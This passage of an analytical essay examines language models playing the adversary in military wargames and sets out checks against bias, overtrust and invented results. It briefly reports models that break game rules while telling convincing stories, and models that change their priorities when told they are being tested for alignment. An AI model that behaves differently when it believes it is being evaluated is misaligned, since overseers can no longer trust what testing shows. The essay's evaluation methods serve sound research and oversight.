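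A program that tries to win can be very hard to beat without resembling any real adversary. Players can learn from any gap it finds in a carrier group's defences, but they learn much less about whether a Chinese admiral would notice the gap or be allowed to exploit it.

Marine Corps officials call the tournament a step towards integrating AI into wargaming. Even if the program beats every officer, the result won't show how well language models play Red. It also won't show how an AI opponent would handle a political crisis like the one near Svalbard, where it would be hard to list every possible move or agree on what counts as winning.

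The US Naval War College has so far concentrated on uses of language models other than playing the adversary, such as analysing games. Its recent game Global 21, the largest in the college's history, involved more than 700 participants over nine 20-hour days. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, describes how the college used language models and a system called MAGE to analyse the game during play. Human analysts worked separately, and the staff then compared the two sets of findings. The article does not describe a language model playing Red.

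Compton and colleagues report that AI tools can struggle to recognise which player decisions matter and to pick out important developments in a complex battle. A model playing Red would need to do both before it could respond sensibly to Blue. The U.S. Naval War College held what it calls the first conference on AI in analytical wargaming on 29 and 30 September (U.S. Naval War College, 2026). Two of its students have built an AI tool that helps commanders examine possible moves and countermoves, which is closer to advising a player than to replacing one.

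### NATO's experiments in Europe

The documented work outside the United States is mostly NATO's. Its Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, held an experiment called Frontlines of Rasputitsa on 28 November 2025. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases. In the first, language models played a complete wargame by themselves. They produced a coherent story but made critical procedural mistakes.

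People joined in the second phase, when the models helped with adjudication, explained the rules and interpreted what players wanted to do. The models were better at teaching the rules than at applying them. For the third phase, the staff rewrote the rules in a more structured form, and the models followed them much better. The centre's short summary contains no figures and doesn't describe officers playing against a model-run Red.

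The first phase shows why a model's fluency is a poor guide to its competence as an opponent. If Red tells a convincing story while breaking the rules, it could beat Blue with moves the game doesn't allow, and Blue might change a sound plan as a result. The later improvement suggests that clearer rules can reduce this problem, but it doesn't show whether Red's goals match the real adversary's.

Other European projects use models in supporting roles. MW COE's *Multidomain Operations Wargame Supported by Generative AI* reports that a chatbot helped participants in a 2025 wargame on mountain warfare digest large amounts of information and compare their options. ITEC's *Artificial Intelligence integration into strategic wargames in NATO HQ SACT* (2025) outlines similar support for scenario writers, players and adjudicators at one of NATO's two strategic headquarters. Garinet and Murphy favour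 AI-generated opponents for young officers, but say that military schools would also have to train instructors and keep evaluating the results.

NATO's use of AI in its major exercises is also at an early stage. Magnuson (2026) reported in June that the alliance had used AI to help organise a major exercise for the first time, on a small scale, and that NATO's leaders had asked for more.

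## What players and sponsors take away, and the checks proposed

A wargame can change what a government does. The escalation in Proud Prophet, a 1983 US wargame, shocked its players and, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent*, contributed to a shift in American policy. If a human Red can influence policy, a model playing Red that escalates too readily or too slowly might leave people with the wrong plan.

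Whether it does so in practice is unknown. No published trial appears to have measured what comparable Blue teams learn from facing a human Red versus a model-run one. Jaffer and Jones compared a human team with GPT-4, but both played the American side against human opponents. Lamparth and colleagues also gave their models the roles of American officials. The evidence on how a model-run Red affects people's conclusions is therefore indirect.

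Such a trial would be easy to design. Control could pass every Red move to Blue on the same form and after the same delay, so that Blue wouldn't know who wrote it. Each team would then write down its plan and what it expected the adversary to do.

Finding enough teams would be much harder. Suppose 40% of the teams that faced a human Red ended up favouring early reinforcement, compared with 60% of those that faced the model. Researchers would need about 95 teams for each kind of Red to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference. With 48 teams in total, the number Lamparth and colleagues had, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more.

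### Whether people trust the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for this bias among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own forces or the enemy's. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

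People with the least background in AI changed their answer after the AI's advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Knowing a little about AI seems to make people more willing to follow its advice, which is a concern if officers have used chatbots but never tested one. But Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so these figures measure the AI's influence more than undue trust in it.

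In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the picture against a guide, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of AI-advised rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. The estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% when the analysis counted only the rounds where the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences between the groups.

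The study also gives a doubtful figure for how often both groups rejected correct AI advice, about 45% of rounds. This makes distrust look like the bigger problem, but many of the "rejections" were probably cadets keeping an answer that was already right. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and an AI gave the advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The study reports 516, so the researchers can't have removed many rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet.

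The cadets' result is encouraging, but they could look at a picture of the aircraft. An officer who reads in a wargame that Russia has banned oil exports has no picture to compare it with. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds than in the easier ones. Judging a foreign government's intentions is harder than identifying an aircraft, and nobody tells the players afterwards whether they were right.

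A system's good record can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. So if a model playing Red makes sensible moves for eight turns, Blue's players may be less likely to question a strange move on the ninth.

### Fluent reasons and a thousand runs

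The AI in the aircraft experiments gave only an identification, but a model-run Red can also give long explanations for its moves. In Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), the Australian wargamer James Moorhouse writes that AI output "all sounds right whether it is or not". Moorhouse also finds that players want to know why Red made a move, and that they soon disengage if the team running the game can't show the reasoning. A plausible explanation therefore keeps players engaged, but it also makes a bad move easier to accept.

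In a set of slides on AI in military decisions, Atkinson argues that a coherent story can hide ambiguity even when the model has made nothing up, and calls this danger "premature closure." Suppose Red moves two divisions to the border. A tired human playing Red might admit that the general only wanted to appear active. A model's rationale might connect the move to an election, gas prices and fear of encirclement, and Blue's officers might stop asking whether it was only an exercise. The slides include no measurements of this effect, but the aircraft experiments couldn't have detected it.

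A large number of runs is also persuasive because the results can look like a forecast. A sponsor is unlikely to report "Colonel Smith's team attacked" as a forecast, but might well report "Red attacked in 71% of 1,000 games" as one. The margin of error around that percentage doesn't account for any bias in the model. An article in War on the Rocks disputes that more technology necessarily makes a wargame more rigorous, and *Thumb on the scale* (2026), by the head of a wargaming consultancy, warns that an invalid game can look valid and mislead the decision-maker.

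Staff can remove some of this unearned authority by attributing results to the model rather than the adversary. It is accurate to write "This version of this model, with this prompt, attacked in 71% of games", whereas "The adversary attacks in 71% of cases" makes a claim about a government whose behavior none of those games tested.

### Five failures and a demand for a safety case

Matlin's *Position* argues that AI is not ready for strategic conflicts and names five failures. Each can appear in a recognisable form when a model plays Red in a wargame.

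*Decision laundering* means passing a human choice through a model so that it looks like independent analysis. Suppose a sponsor who wants more air defences approves a persona prompt that describes Red as fond of missile strikes. Red opens with missiles in 80 of 100 games, and the staff report in their briefing that AI analysis has identified missiles as the main threat. The staff may not have lied, but they wrote the finding into the prompt. Slides from a British wargaming conference, Connections UK's *Dangers and Benefits of Generative AI use in Wargaming* (2025), warn that AI can't take responsibility for its actions, so nobody would take responsibility for the sponsor's choice.

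*Adjudication opacity* means that nobody can trace why a move had the result it did. If Blue loses half a convoy, its players can look up the table under rigid rules or argue with a human umpire. A model will explain its ruling on request, but the explanation is just more generated text. Seminars at the US Army War College already used models to speed up adjudication in the 2026 academic year, according to War Room (2026). *Thumb on the scale* cites British guidance that adjudicators should give reasons for their rulings and state their confidence. Staff could ask a model for the same, then repeat the ruling twenty times to check its stated confidence against how often the result changes.

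*Role collapse* occurs when roles that should be separate merge. In the staff college game in Kansas, the same model wrote the enemy's response and decided how well it worked. A model doing both may have access to Red's secret orders when it decides whether Blue's patrol noticed anything. Giving each role its own request and record of the game prevents such leaks, although the roles still share one model's tendencies.

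In *escalation through adjudication*, the conflict grows because of how the model describes the results, although no player chose to escalate. For example, Red sends patrol boats to shadow a survey ship, and the model writes that one of them rammed it and killed four of the crew. Both sides then respond to deaths that neither ordered, and the ramming counts as Red's escalation in the final tally. Banning such inventions would make the game dull, and Hogan and Brennen call hallucination "the key to making open-ended LLM wargames work". Staff can instead log Red's orders and the results separately, and count escalation from the orders.

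A *failure of strategic imagination* keeps the game within a familiar range of ideas. A Red that wants to close a port might blockade, mine or bomb it in a thousand games without ever buying the company that runs the cranes. The wording would differ every time, so the games would look varied, and Blue's staff might believe they had covered the threats.

People can produce most of these failures without a computer, as both the game Rubel watched in 2000 and the Japanese game of Midway showed.

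Matlin proposes an auditable safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a particular use is acceptably safe. Engineers write safety cases for systems whose failure could kill people. For a model-run Red, the argument might start from a narrow claim, such as that this Red is good enough to find gaps in a port's defences. The same Red might still be unfit for estimating how likely an attack is. The safety case would then set out the tests that support the claim, the conditions in which they hold and the results that would make the sponsor stop using the model. To be auditable, it must be open to checking by an outsider, who would need the prompts, the model version and the game records.

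Few human red teams could pass such an audit. A sponsor can't show that a retired diplomat playing China escalates as often as the real China would, or rerun the diplomat's decisions with one sentence of the briefing changed. Human designers also bias games. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that the usual way of building scenarios pulls games towards the worst case, so that "all roads lead to war" and players make worse decisions.

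The model does better than a human specialist on repeatability, because an auditor can replay its decision hundreds of times. The specialist, however, can answer questions about a move, may know things nobody has published, and has a reputation to lose.

Requiring proof that every Red is accurate would stop most wargaming. A fairer rule would be that a model must be no worse for the purpose than the Red it replaces, but showing that would take something like the missing trial. Until someone runs one, sponsors could at least hold models and the Reds they replace to the same rule, and ask for the most evidence when a game will influence a budget or a war plan.

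### More possibilities, with a person choosing among them

Supporters of AI simulation think planners already consider too few possibilities. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay describes supplying a language model with doctrine, historical cases and insights from wargames, and requiring it to weigh escalation against restraint explicitly. He simulated crises such as a US-China war over Taiwan in 2030 hundreds of times under varying conditions.

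In the games, a side tended to use nuclear weapons when it was about to lose the conventional war in one region, rather than when its state was collapsing. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and decisive victories were rare. A planner who had prepared only for nuclear use by a collapsing regime could learn from the first result, even if real governments seldom behaved that way.

Keay describes the goal as exploration rather than prediction. But "usually" and "rare" describe frequencies, and a model's frequencies are a guide to real crises only if the model is accurate. Keay also reports reaching similar conclusions through tabletop exercises with people and through political-military analysis. This support is weaker because the model was given insights from wargames beforehand, and those insights may explain the agreement.

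Payne argues that simulation will become a powerful tool if researchers can establish where models do and don't imitate human reasoning. In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan, Song and colleagues (2025) argued that models were approaching expert-level strategic planning and called for more research on safety and explainability. Better planning would help a model find weaknesses in Blue's defences, but it wouldn't necessarily make the model more like the adversary, whose own planning may be poor.

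Panda and Reddie propose a compromise that would keep the extra ideas and leave a person in charge of Red. A model would help the human Red players think through the adversary's likely responses and help the control team judge whether an unusual move was plausible. Before the game, it could prepare answers to questions players are likely to ask and look for inconsistencies in the scenario that might lead players to dispute it. Afterwards, it could search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when players' stated reasons didn't fit their decisions.

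Panda and Reddie argue that none of this requires a model to simulate human judgement. That is true of sorting notes but less true of suggesting what Moscow would do next, because the suggestion still depends on how the model represents Moscow, even if a specialist can reject it. In *Might wargaming be another instance where “Anything you can do, AI can do better”?*, Ellison and Shepherd (2025) likewise conclude that AI can only play a supporting role in games meant to assess or improve human decisions.

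An assisted Red still needs scarce specialists, so it gives up much of the saving that made models attractive. It also moves the risk of automation bias from Blue to Red, because specialists who start from a model's polished suggestions may not think of other options.

Participants in the aircraft experiments had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice. As a precaution, a Red player could likewise write a move first, then read the model's suggestions and decide whether to change it. If staff keep both versions, they can see afterwards how much of Red's play came from the model.

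### Which check catches which fault

Staff should fix the model version before running any other check, since an update could make the earlier results useless. They should also record the prompt, the temperature and the language of the briefing. Otherwise, they might credit Blue's new plan for a change in Red's behaviour that came from a change in these settings. Companies retire old versions of their models, so a model that the organisation can store on its own machines is safer for a two-year series of games.

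Staff can spot one model's quirks by running **several models**. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which tested eight models in a bargaining game about Greenland, compares using a mix of models to requiring diversity in a diplomatic team. League and Dawson also recommend varying the vendor and the version. Staff learn more when the models disagree than when they agree. If one model in four attacks the port, staff have found either a quirk or a threat worth examining, but if all four attack it, the move may still come from text that they all trained on.

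**Varied prompts and goals** can reveal two faults. If staff reword the briefing without changing any facts, Red's choices should stay roughly the same; if they don't, Red is unstable. If staff change Red's goal or remove a deadline, they can see how much of its aggression came from the designer's choices. Staff should include a prompt that lowers escalation among these variations, but shouldn't make it the default just because its results look reasonable. The prompt also shouldn't mention a test, since Chupilkin found that models change their priorities when told that someone is testing their alignment.

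**Altered historical cases** test whether a model is repeating memorized history. In October 1962 the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles from Cuba after the US had imposed a naval blockade, promised not to invade and secretly offered to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Staff could run the crisis as it happened, then again without the blockade or either concession. If the model withdraws the missiles just as often in both versions, it is probably repeating the historical outcome. Passing this test shows that the model responds to the facts of the scenario, but not that it represents today's Russia accurately.

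**Blind rating** by country experts can catch caricature, wrong institutions, and legal or economic blunders like the simulated Russia's offer of gas to Poland. The experts would read moves by human and model-run Reds in the same crisis without knowing which were which. Someone would first have to rewrite all the moves in the same short format, because tidy prose could reveal which ones are the model's. Blinding would remove one doubt about the Arctic game, whose reviewers apparently knew they were judging a machine, but it can't catch mistakes that the experts also believe.

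**Running a human Red in parallel** is the most expensive check and probably the most useful. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* calls a matched human baseline, with the same actions and role prompts, the strongest next step for its own research. A sponsor could do this at only three or four important moments, giving a few specialists in another room the same file as the model and having them write their own move before they see the model's. A second version of the file, with a different move by Blue, would expose errors that depend on what Blue does.

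**Logs of rejected options** help show whether Red's range is too narrow. Wolfe wants models to explain the alternatives they turned down, but a model can write a convincing list of alternatives that it would never have chosen. Saving the position and generating the move fifty times is a better test. If all fifty are blockades, Red had no real alternative, even if its explanation lists several. Staff should also log the Red moves that Blue's players dismiss. Turn Zero says that a move dismissed with "that would never happen" is often one of the more useful products of the day, provided that a person writes it down. When a model plays Red, the players may be right to dismiss the move, so the log should include their reason.

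The debrief is the last chance to separate findings from artefacts of how the model played Red. For each proposed conclusion, the analyst can ask which Red move it depends on and whether it would still hold if the real adversary did something else. The allies' split over a second boarding in the Arctic game passes that test because it is a finding about the allies. "Russia will respond to a boarding by banning oil exports" depends entirely on the model's choice, so the analyst should list it as an assumption to test or leave it out.
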